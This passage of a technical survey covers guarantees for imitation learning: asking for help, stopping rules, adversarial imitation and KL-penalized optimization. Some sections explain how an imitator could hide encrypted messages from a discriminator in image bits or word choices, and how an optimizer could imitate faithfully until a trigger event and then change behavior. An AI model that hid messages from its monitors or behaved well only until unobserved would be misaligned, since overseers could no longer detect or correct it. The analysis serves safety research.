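The extra risk R compares the learner and the demonstrator only in the situations the learner reaches. It therefore doesn't count the harm if the learner steers into a situation the demonstrator would have avoided and then acts as the demonstrator would there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this harm by comparing the total rewards of the learner and the demonstrator when each runs separately from the same starting point, with no resets.

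Without help, no learner can do well on this measure. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and by then the outcome is permanent.

The proof starts with an ordinary learner that sees the right action after every guess, and shows that it still works when it sees the right action only at randomly chosen steps. It then adds the similarity check, which limits the harm from each remaining mistake. Finally, it shows that the resulting algorithm, without further changes, also earns nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Because the earlier guarantee holds for every v at once, v can be the probability that the next state falls in a given set. This shows that the learner's states have nearly the same distribution as the demonstrator's. The argument requires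 that copying an action from a similar state changes the distribution over next states only slightly, as measured by total variation.

If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total loss and the number of queries are both of order H^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The average loss per step therefore goes to zero, even though some mistakes can never be undone and the number of possible states is unlimited. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier proof of this kind. But progress is again very slow, and for n = 10, the average loss and the share of steps with a query would reach 1% after about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly. The learner must observe the full state and always have a demonstrator to ask.

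### Stopping when the records run out

*Learning When to Stop* concerns a learner that cannot ask questions while it trains. The learner has the demonstrator's states and actions in a training environment but only the states in a test environment, and the two environments may respond to actions in completely different ways. For example, a company might have complete driving records from one city, including the steering, but only dashcam video from a second city where it wants to operate.

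The company wants a policy and a rule for stopping it. In the training environment, the policy should rarely stop. In the test environment, its costs before it stops should be close to the demonstrator's over the same steps. Either goal is trivial alone, since a policy can meet the first by never stopping and the second by always stopping.

For a deterministic demonstrator, an algorithm called *SeqRejectron* works as follows.

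1. It keeps every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions.
2. It picks any of these as the *base policy*, the one that will drive.
3. It uses the recordings from the test environment to choose a small set of other surviving policies, called *validators*.
4. In use, the base policy acts until some validator would take a different action. Then it stops.

If every surviving policy were a validator, the car would always stop before its first mistake, because the demonstrator's own policy is among them. But the car would hardly ever drive, because at least one of so many policies would probably disagree at almost every new junction, even in the first city. The set of validators therefore has to be small and still catch most mistakes, although nobody knows which surviving policy is the demonstrator's.

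On a given recorded drive in the second city, each surviving policy has a first moment when it would depart from the base policy. The validators fail if the demonstrator's policy departs strictly before all of them. Suppose an opponent draws the demonstrator's policy at random from some distribution, and the company draws K validators from the same distribution. The K + 1 draws are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two of them changes no probabilities. Each is therefore equally likely to depart strictly first, so the chance that the demonstrator's policy does is at most 1/(K + 1). About 1/ρ validators are enough to keep this chance below ρ. With 100 validators, it is less than 1%, however long the drive is and however many policies survive.

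This argument assumes the company knows the opponent's distribution. The *minimax theorem* from game theory removes this assumption. If the company has a good reply to every distribution, it also has a single way of choosing validators at random that works against every policy.

The validators also have to work on new drives, and the bound for new drives grows with the number of validators times log|Π|. Halving the error requires twice as many validators and therefore about four times as many runs. To bring both the stopping rate and the cost, measured as a fraction of the largest possible cost, down to about ε, the company needs on the order of log|Π|/ε² runs of each kind. Suppose log|Π| is one million and the company allows a 1% chance of misleading data. With 540 billion runs of each kind and 1,800 validators, the theorem guarantees that the car stops in at most 0.7% of runs in the first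 city. In the second city, it departs from the demonstrator before stopping in at most 2.8% of runs, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a catastrophe in one run out of 36.

The theorem doesn't limit how often the car stops in the second city, so a car that stopped at the first junction of every drive there would satisfy it. A separate bound does limit stopping, but it includes the total variation between the demonstrator's state trajectories in the two cities, so it gives no information when the cities differ greatly.

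### Random and unrepresentable demonstrators

If the demonstrator acts at random, small differences between policies are harmless on their own but can add up. In this case, the algorithm keeps every policy whose log loss is close to the lowest and uses the best-fitting one as the base policy. At each step it adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the base policy's action probabilities and each validator's, and it stops when any total exceeds a threshold. If the email program grants half of all refund requests and a validator would grant 60%, each request adds about 0.010, so with a threshold of 0.1 the program stops at the tenth request.

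The guarantee for random demonstrators is much weaker. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of (log|Π|)²/ε⁵ runs with recorded actions, or (log|Π|)²/ε⁴ without them. If log|Π| is again a million and ε is 0.01, that is about 10²² and 10²⁰ runs. *Learning When to Stop* proves that the number of runs with recorded actions must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³ if the base policy has to come from the class, even when each run has a single step. Nobody has closed the gap between 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁵.

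Another version covers deterministic demonstrators whom the learner can't represent. Because there might not be a candidate that matches all the records, the algorithm penalizes validators that disagree with the records instead of excluding those validators. For each candidate, take the chance that it departs from the demonstrator at some point in a run, using the environment where that chance is higher. Let Δ be the smallest of these chances. With unlimited data, the stopping rate and the cost are both at most about 2√Δ. If the best candidate departs in one run out of 10,000, the bound is about 2%. A similar result holds if the two sets of recordings come from different people.

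The paper tested the version for random demonstrators on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing simulation. Training had no wind, while testing added wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 recorded runs of each kind and three validators, the learner seldom handed over control in still air but often did in wind, which brought costs closer to the demonstrator's. However, the paper chose the validators with a simple heuristic, and the threshold was far too high for the theorem to apply. The theorem would have allowed a difference of at least 12 in unhalved squared Hellinger distance, which has a maximum of 2. The experiment supports the idea of validators but provides little evidence about the guarantee.

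### When stopping or asking is unsafe

The main guarantee in *Learning When to Stop* doesn't count anything that happens after the stop, so a car that stopped on a railway crossing would score as well as one that stopped in a parking lot. In the paper's alternative version, the demonstrator takes over and costs are counted until the end of the run. This limits the risk of handing over a situation that the demonstrator can't rescue. When the demonstrator's random choices don't affect costs, this version needs only about 1/ε³ runs with recorded actions. It still assumes that the demonstrator takes control immediately.

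For the email program, stopping usually means saving a draft, which causes little more than a delay. But the program could do harm if it stopped halfway through a job, for instance after closing a customer's old account but before opening the new one.

A car has less time to wait for the demonstrator's answer, since at 100 kilometers an hour it travels about 280 meters in ten seconds. In Plaut and colleagues' model, a query is exactly as safe as having the demonstrator act at that step. For a car, that would be true only if the demonstrator were already watching the road.

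If the demonstrator may be absent, the learner needs something safe to do alone. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy can lose an unlimited amount. They give a cautious algorithm whose average loss goes to zero if situations come independently from a fixed distribution and similar situations have similar rewards. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar ones. In that case the only safe choice is to abstain forever, which teaches the learner nothing. Their theory assumes that abstaining is safe everywhere, which isn't true for a car in fast traffic.

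When many systems ask for help at once, the people answering can fall behind, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Human "fleet response" agents answer the cars' questions, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the late responses added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

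The outage also disrupted cellular networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that robotaxis could lose contact with their human helpers, and that hundreds could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. Some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote helpers treat each car as independent.

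The query theorems limit how many queries a single learner sends over a long time, but a company has to staff for the busiest hour. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one query every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can roughly keep up. If a blackout makes each car send a query every ten minutes, the company needs at least 100 people, even though a six-hour blackout would raise the year's total by only about 4%. Copies of one learner are especially likely to send queries at the same time, because the same situations are unfamiliar to all of them.

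### The assumptions compared

The pessimistic Bayesian imitator needs no measure of similarity and works with a random demonstrator, but its guarantee depends on the prior weight of the true policy. In the table, H is the number of steps, n the number of dimensions of a situation, and ε the target error. The rates leave out constants and logarithms of H and ε.

| Result | What it assumes | What it bounds | How often it needs help |
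|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | True policy has positive prior weight, which the developer can estimate; nobody reacts to who acted; demonstrator always answers | Probability of any event, apart from a failure chance of α/w | At most order H^(2/3) queries, with a very large constant |
| Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Deterministic demonstrator from a known, learnable class; similar situations carry similar risks; demonstrator always answers | Extra chance of catastrophe, of order H^(−1/(2n+1)) | Order H^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries |
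| Irreversible dynamics (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | As above, and copying an action from a similar state has similar effects on the next state | Total lost reward, of order H^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Order H^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries |
| SeqRejectron, deterministic (*Learning When to Stop*) | Demonstrator in the class; state recordings from the test environment; stopping is free | Extra cost before stopping, at most ε with log\|Π\|/ε² runs of each kind | Stops in at most ε of training-environment runs; no general limit elsewhere |
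| SeqRejectron, random | As for deterministic | Extra cost before stopping, at most ε with (log\|Π\|)²/ε⁵ runs with actions and (log\|Π\|)²/ε⁴ without | As for deterministic |
| SeqRejectron, misspecified | Deterministic demonstrator; some candidate departs in at most a share Δ of runs in either environment | Extra cost before stopping, about 2√Δ with unlimited data | Stops in about 2√Δ of training-environment runs; no general limit elsewhere |

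## What fooling a discriminator does and does not prove

Adversarial imitation needs only recorded runs and an environment to practice in, whereas an imitator that asks for help needs a demonstrator available during training. While the imitator practices, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell its behavior from the demonstrator's, and the imitator learns to behave in ways that are harder to tell apart from the demonstrator's. If even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the imitator takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does. That is a weaker property than having the same distribution over whole runs, and real discriminators are far from the best possible.

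### The game between policy and discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) adapted the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images through the same kind of adversarial training. The discriminator D takes one state s and one action a and returns a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for the imitator's state-action pairs and low for the demonstrator's. Training repeats three steps.

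1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces new runs.
2. The discriminator's weights change so that D rises on the imitator's pairs and falls on the demonstrator's.
3. The policy's weights change by a small step of reinforcement learning, which treats log D(s, a) as the cost of each pair and lowers the total cost.

With π for the imitator and π* for the demonstrator, the objective is

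$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda\,\mathrm{entropy}(\pi).$$

The last term rewards varied behavior, but Ho and Ermon needed it on only one of their nine tasks.

Let ρ(s, a) be the imitator's occupancy measure, expressed as a share of its steps, and ρ*(s, a) the demonstrator's. An ideal discriminator can choose its output for each pair separately, so it maximizes ρ log D + ρ* log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

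$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)+\rho^*(s,a)}.$$

An ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 where the imitator and demonstrator behave alike and 2/3 where the imitator does something twice as often as the demonstrator. Substituting this discriminator into the objective, without the entropy term, gives 2·JS(ρ, ρ*) − 2 log 2, where ρ and ρ* are the occupancy measures of the imitator and demonstrator. The policy that does best against an ideal discriminator therefore minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these measures, which is zero only if they are identical.

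Ho and Ermon tested the method on simulated control tasks. On most of the harder tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On Humanoid, a walking figure, it matched the demonstrator, while behavior cloning stayed below 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, Reacher. The method also required about as much practice as the demonstrator needed to learn the tasks from a reward. An email program would have to practice on simulated customers or on real ones, who would be exposed to its mistakes.

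The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the method as the standard example of matching occupancy measures, and treats the choice of distance between these measures as the central question.

### How the error grows with the horizon

The theory of this method usually gives later rewards less weight, by a factor γ per step. The *effective horizon* is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps if γ is 0.99.

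Xu, Li and Yu (2019) show in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* that, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a total variation of x between occupancy measures changes the total reward by at most 2x/(1 − γ). An average total variation of y between the two policies' choices in the demonstrator's states can lead to a total variation of up to y/(1 − γ) between occupancy measures, because early mistakes change which states come later. Cloning controls y, so its bound contains the horizon factor 1/(1 − γ) twice. With γ at 0.99, an x of 0.01 limits the loss to 2, while a y of 0.01 gives a limit of 200, which is already the largest possible loss.

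Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, express the same contrast in terms of what each method minimizes:

$$\text{cloning: }\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_1},\qquad \text{adversarial: }O\!\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\Big).$$

R_max is the largest reward per step, ε₁ is the average forward KL per step in the demonstrator's states, and ε₂ is the Jensen–Shannon or a similar divergence between occupancy measures. Xu and colleagues say that this doesn't make adversarial imitation better overall. The two errors are different quantities, and a small ε₂ may be much harder to reach. The comparison also uses the older, per-step analysis of cloning. Log-loss cloning has a better guarantee than that if the learner can represent the demonstrator.

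In experiments on three simulated robots with three demonstrations each, cloning fell behind as the effective horizon grew. It was competitive when it had many demonstrations.

### Which differences the discriminator can detect

With finite data, an ideal discriminator could perfectly separate two batches of threads by the same employee. The batches have no thread in common, so it could memorize which thread belongs to which batch. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove a version of this by showing that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a bell curve in many dimensions and any finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum. Ho and Ermon likewise point out that an imitator that matched the records exactly would have to avoid every state and action missing from them.

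A real discriminator is a network of limited size. Theorists therefore study the *neural network distance*, the largest difference in average output that any discriminator in a class 𝒟 can achieve:

$$d_{\mathcal D}(\rho^*,\rho)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal D}\big\{\mathbb E_{\rho^*}[D(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\rho}[D(s,a)]\big\}.$$

For m pairs from each side, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

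$$d_{\mathcal D}(\rho^*,\rho)\le \text{fit}+\text{complexity}+12\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\hat\varepsilon.$$

The fit term is the smallest distance that any available policy achieves on the data, and ε̂ is how far above that minimum training stops. Complexity measures how well the discriminators could fit random labels, and Δ is the largest absolute value of their output. If Δ is 1 and δ is 1%, bringing the square-root term down to 0.01 takes 7.6 million pairs. A company with 1,000 runs a day of 100 steps each would collect that many in 76 days, but it would need 21 million years to collect enough to bring the term down to one in a million.

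This bound treats the pairs as independent draws, although consecutive steps of a thread depend on each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) allow for this dependence in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by assuming that the influence of past steps decays exponentially fast while the demonstrator acts. This assumption is doubtful for customers who remember how the company treated them last year.

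To get from this distance to lost reward, Xu and colleagues need the true reward r to lie in the *span* of the discriminators, so that r is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. If ‖r‖ is the smallest possible total size of the weights, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\|r\|}{1-\gamma}\Big(\text{fit}+\text{complexity}+12\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\hat\varepsilon\Big).$$

Whether this result applies to a catastrophe depends mainly on the span condition. If the discriminators receive the wording of a reply and the size of a refund, but not the recipient's address, then no weighted sum of them depends on the address. The theorem therefore does not cover a reward that penalizes leaks, and a program could send every thread to an outsider and still have a distance of zero.

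Including the address would satisfy the condition, but the weights might have to be enormous. If a leak costs $100 million and the discriminators' outputs lie between −1 and 1, ‖r‖ is at least 50 million. If the effective horizon is 100 and the sum in brackets is 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of up to $50 million.

If the discriminator class contains only constant functions, the distance is always zero and the imitator learns nothing from training. A richer class can represent more rewards with smaller weights, but its complexity is higher, so the bound needs more data. Xu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they penalized discriminators whose output changes steeply between similar inputs. A moderate penalty worked better than a heavy one or none.

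### Newer bounds

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) have the imitator also learn a model of the environment. In each round, their algorithm chooses from a class ℛ a reward function that separates the demonstrator from the imitator's past policies. It keeps every environment model that fits the observations nearly as well as the best one, and plans with the one that predicts the most reward.

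If total reward is at most 1, the number of demonstrations needed for a loss of at most ε under every reward in ℛ is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the largest variance, over the rewards in ℛ, of the demonstrator's total reward. The horizon does not appear, and log|ℛ| replaces the log|Π| in the bounds for cloning. The amount of practice needed also grows with 1/ε², and with the complexity of the environment models. In the worst case with a random demonstrator, no algorithm can manage with fewer than about σ²/ε² demonstrations.

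For rare catastrophes, the comparison can reverse in favor of cloning. Suppose the employee is deterministic, log|Π| is one million, log|ℛ| is 1,000 and σ² is 0.1. Leaving out constants, the adversarial bound is about a million runs for an ε of 0.01, and the cloning bound is 100 million. For an ε of one in a million, the adversarial bound is 100 trillion runs and the cloning bound is one trillion. Li and colleagues explain that cloning only has to match the employee's actions, while adversarial imitation has to match how often each situation arises, and that frequency also depends on which customers happened to write.

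The theorem's version of the span condition is that the true reward must belong to ℛ. If ℛ contains only one reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, because someone has already specified what to value. The theorem's guarantee applies when each run uses a single policy, taken from a randomly chosen training round. A small share of runs therefore uses policies from early in training, which matters for safety.

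In tests with 64 demonstrations, a practical version scored 5,816 on Humanoid, close to the demonstrator's 5,885. Ho and Ermon's method scored 1,614 and cloning 343. The gap was much smaller on two other robots, and on one of them an earlier adversarial method did slightly better.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a faster rate in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, even for random demonstrators. Their bound is of order 1/K + 1/N for N demonstrations and K rounds of practice. It applies to a *regularized* gap, which includes penalties on the adversary's choice of reward and on the learner's policy. This gap can understate rare differences. For example, with a penalty of half the sum of squared rewards, the adversary's best score is half the sum of the squared differences between occupancy measures. A leak that takes up one in a million of the program's steps then adds only half a trillionth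 to this score.

### The same frequencies in different runs

An imitator can match a demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly and still behave differently over a whole run. For example, a demonstrator might toss a fair coin once to pick left or right and keep to that choice for ten steps, while the imitator tosses a coin at every step. Both go left half the time at each step, so if the state doesn't record earlier choices, their occupancy measures are identical, and a discriminator that sees only single state-action pairs can do no better than guess. But the imitator keeps to one direction in only 2 of its 1,024 equally likely sequences. In the other 99.8% of runs it mixes directions, which the demonstrator never does, so the total variation distance between their distributions over runs is 0.998.

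A company could meet this problem whenever it records more than one employee. One might write 3 April as 03/04 and another as 04/03. Each is consistent within a thread, and customers can work out which date is meant. A program that chooses the format separately for each message will give some customers two different deadlines.

In Ho and Ermon's theory, an occupancy measure determines the policy, but only among policies without memory. The pair of employees, treated as one demonstrator, has a memory because its later messages depend on who started the thread. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) reviews the general result that, for discounted runs, any policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows that this can fail for undiscounted runs that never end.

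Putting the whole history into the state removes the ambiguity, because the discriminator then receives the thread so far along with the next reply and could detect that the date format has changed. But almost every history is now unique, which makes memorizing easier and means more data is needed to tell a real difference from an accidental one.

Matching occupancy helps limit the risk of a disaster that happens in one step, such as a reply that leaks a secret. If the occupancy measure weights all H steps of a run equally, the expected number of leaks per run is H times the share of steps with a leak. The chance of a leak is therefore at most H·(ρ*(leak) + TV), where TV is the total variation between the occupancy measures. For this bound to guarantee a chance of at most one in a million over 100 steps, TV must be at most one in 100 million, even if the employee never leaks. No such bound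 holds for a secret revealed across ten individually harmless replies unless the state records the earlier replies.

### An action with a probability of one in a million

Suppose the program copies the employee perfectly, except that on one step in a million it forwards the thread to an outsider, which the employee never does. Against an ideal discriminator, this raises the objective by 0.69 millionths. A discriminator that returns 1 for leaks and 0 for everything else gives a neural network distance of exactly one millionth. At 100,000 steps a day, the program leaks a thread every ten days on average.

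Training hardly penalizes leaks. The ideal discriminator returns almost exactly 1/2 for ordinary actions, which gives a penalty of −0.69, and 1 for a leak, which gives a penalty of 0. The penalty for a leak is therefore only 0.69 higher than for an ordinary reply, whatever harm the leak does. For comparison, the penalty for an action that the program takes twice as often as the employee is 0.29 higher than for an ordinary one. The program also leaks only once in a million steps, so a change that made leaks ten times as common would still lower the objective if it improved the match on ordinary replies by more than about 6 in a million.

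A real discriminator also has to learn what a leak looks like, and if each round of practice has 50,000 steps, only about one round in 20 contains one. Adversarial training has an advantage over cloning because the program's own leaks can appear during practice and count against it. But the pressure to reduce leaks is proportional to how often they occur, so it fades as they become rarer.

### A small repertoire that passes every test

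Arora and colleagues prove that a generator can keep its distance from the real distribution, as measured by a discriminator with p parameters, below ε by storing on the order of p/ε² real samples, up to logarithmic factors, and drawing from them at random. With a million parameters and an ε of 0.01, that is around 10 billion samples. Even that many emails would be a tiny part of what the employee might write, so the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the employee's could be close to 1.

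A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of noticeably different discriminators, so a generator that stores enough real samples can make the average output of every one close to its average on the real distribution. More training data doesn't help the discriminator, because its size is the limit. Arora and colleagues also show that a mixture of roughly p/ε² fairly simple generators can always fool such a discriminator. Fooling the discriminator is therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned the real distribution.

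The stored-sample generator is an awkward model of an email program because it produces complete items, whereas a policy controls only its own actions and has to respond to whatever a customer writes. Its fault is also one of omission, since it outputs only what the employee wrote. But the result shows how different two distributions can be even when no discriminator of a given size can distinguish them.

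A simple test can reveal that a generator produces few different outputs. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) uses the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a sample of s outputs is likely to contain a duplicate, the generator probably has only about s² different outputs. If a generator has 10 billion equally likely outputs, a sample of about 118,000 has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The test would not detect a program that produces varied outputs but occasionally leaks.

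### When judging is harder than imitating

Taylor et al. (2016) considered this kind of training as a route to "robust human imitation", a system that answers questions as a particular person would, with some statistical guarantee. They were concerned that the judge might not be capable enough. If it can assess grammar but not content, training produces grammatical answers that may not be correct. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a 2016 conference talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether the judge has to be smarter than the imitator, and by how much.

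A discriminator may not be able to judge an imitator reliably even if it is smarter than the imitator. Taylor et al. note that copying a novel is easier than detecting the copying, since the discriminator would have to search everything the imitator might have copied from. They also describe a system that draws cats and hides messages in the least significant bits of the image, which would normally be random. If it encrypts the messages with the recipient's public key, a discriminator without the private key has no effective way to tell them from random bits, however intelligent it is. An email program could hide messages in its choice of synonyms in the same way. No discriminator that a company could run would then detect the harm, even with a larger network.

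The game does not reward an imitator for hiding messages, so the worry is mainly about imitators that acquire the habit some other way. The discriminator could not train that habit out of them. Taylor et al. mention Christiano's proposal that a system produce a report with each action to help the judge, such as a list of the works a story borrows from. They do not say what the report would have to contain to expose an offense nobody had thought of.

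## Optimizing a reward while staying close to an imitator

Developers usually train an imitator further. For example, a company whose program answers email as the employee would can use reinforcement learning to raise customers' ratings of its replies. Ratings are an imperfect measure of what the company wants, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the imitator, which then serves as the *base policy*. Cohen and colleagues say in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers train the leading language models this way. They cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that show why a penalty seems necessary. As training on a proxy reward moved a policy away from its base, a second reward that stood in for the true goal rose at first and then fell.

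### The objective and its solution

Let β be the base policy, U(x) the reward for a run x, and λ the weight of the penalty. The developer looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[U(x)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta).$$

If the policy alone determines the outcome, as when a model writes one reply to one message, the best policy is

$$\pi^{\text{opt}}(x)=\frac{\beta(x)\,e^{U(x)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x\beta(x)\,e^{U(x)/\lambda}.$$

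This is because solving this formula for U(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π^opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π^opt. For longer runs, the same formula holds at each step if we replace U with the highest achievable expected total of later rewards minus later penalties. Zhou and colleagues show that, in this setting, a policy falls short of the optimum by λ times its expected total KL divergence from the optimal policy.

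The exponential makes the best policy very sensitive to λ. Suppose the base policy leaks a thread once in a billion replies, and a flawed rating model gives leaks a reward of 1 and all other replies 0. With λ at 0.1, the best policy leaks once in 45,000 replies. With λ at 0.05 it leaks in 33% of replies, and with λ at 0.04 in 99%. Leaks increase much less if ordinary replies also earn a high reward. If they earned 0.9, a λ of 0.05 would make leaks only about seven times as common as under the base policy.

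### What a budget allows when the imitation is perfect

Developers can also fix a *KL budget*, the largest divergence from the base policy allowed over a whole run. We assume for now that the base policy copies the employee exactly. The earlier reverse KL calculation then gives the maximum probability of a bad event under any optimizer that stays within the budget.

| KL budget for the run | Employee's probability is one in a billion | Employee's probability is 10⁻²⁰ | Employee's probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
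|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 5.9% | 2.4% | 0.45% |
| 5 nats | 27% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 10 nats | 52% | 23% | 4.4% |
| 20 nats | 97% | 45% | 8.8% |

An optimizer reaches these figures if the reward favors only the bad event. It can use all ten nats on a single decision, so the limit is less strict than the average of 0.1 nats per step over 100 steps may suggest.

The KL budget does rule out events that are impossible under the base policy, since giving them any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) relies on a similar property. It notes that staying close to the policy that produced the data does not guarantee safety if the data include unsafe states, so it starts from a policy that stays within a safe set.

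A limit on total variation gives no such protection. As noted earlier, only reward-optimal actions gain probability under such a limit. To see why, suppose some other action had gained probability. Moving a little of that gain to a sequence of optimal actions would raise the expected reward. It would not increase the total variation, because the decrease in one place would offset any increase in the other. The original policy was therefore not the best one within the limit. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a common reply that is merely good also gains probability. Cohen and colleagues conclude that total variation is a much worse choice, but the size of the limit also matters. A total variation of 0.01 keeps the leak rate near 1%, far below what a KL limit of 10 nats allows.

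### Why the two guarantees do not combine

In practice the base policy is only an approximation of the employee. Because KL has no triangle inequality, a small forward KL from employee to imitator and a budget on the reverse KL from optimized policy to imitator don't together keep the optimized policy close to the employee. With τ for the employee's policy, the exact relation is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)+\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\beta(x)}{\tau(x)}\Big].$$

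The last term is the log-ratio of the imitator's probability of a run to the employee's, averaged over the *optimized* policy's runs. Training controls the same log-ratio, with its sign reversed, only on average over the employee's runs. It therefore has little effect on runs that the employee almost never produces, and a flawed reward may favor those runs.

Suppose the employee leaks once in a billion runs and the imitator once in a thousand. The forward KL from the employee to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But an optimizer allowed to diverge from the imitator by one nat can leak in 22% of runs, which puts it 4.1 nats from the employee.

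The guarantees do combine if the imitator never makes any run more than C times as probable as the employee does. The last term is then at most log C, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)+\log C.$$

A weaker condition also works. A standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan bounds the average of any quantity f under π by KL(π‖β) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under β. Taking f to be the log-ratio of β to τ gives

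$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)\le 2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)+\log\big(1+\chi^2(\beta\,\|\,\tau)\big).$$

In the example, C is a million, and the bounds are 14.8 nats from the first rule and 8.9 from the second.

Both rules need a finite C, which behavior cloning does not guarantee. A network that gives every word some positive probability has no finite C if the employee would never write one of those words. Even when C is finite, ratios multiply over a run, so an excess of 10% at each step could add 9.5 nats over 100 steps.

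### Why a Bayesian imitator leaves room for simple plans

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that, for at least one kind of ideal learner, the gap can be harmful even with plenty of data.

The setting is a single long life in which trusted people choose the first k actions. The base policy ξ is a Bayesian imitator that averages over all computable policies, with a prior weight that halves for every extra bit of program length. This is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The optimizer's utility function U scores the whole life between 0 and 1. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its argument, and h is the history so far.

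Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any score v below the best expected score, there is a policy that expects more than v from then on and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\log2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

The constant d covers the code for a search routine and a few "if" statements. The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound. The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy acts, how much data the imitator has, or how safely the people behaved.

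The proof builds a modified copy of every candidate in the mixture.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected score above v. The search needs the number v·ξ(h) as its target.
2. For each candidate, make a copy that acts like the original until E has happened and then follows the policy from the search. The copy's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
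3. Until E happens, a copy and its original make identical predictions. The data therefore cannot favor one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. When E happens, the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict that the employee will now maximize U.
5. The mixture therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The log-ratio never exceeds Δ log 2, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.

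For the email program, E might be the first message of a new year. The imitator has no data on what the employee does in that year, so it assigns some probability to any simple change of behavior. Sampling from the imitator would almost never produce such a change, but an optimizer can search for one. The optimizer can also imitate faithfully until a suitable event occurs, which uses none of the budget, and then change its behavior.

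More data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived", because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, after slightly fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, step 2⁴⁰ has not yet arrived, and a program needs little more than the number 40 to describe its arrival. However, the simplest future event may be very far off, and it doesn't matter in practice if the program will be retired before it happens.

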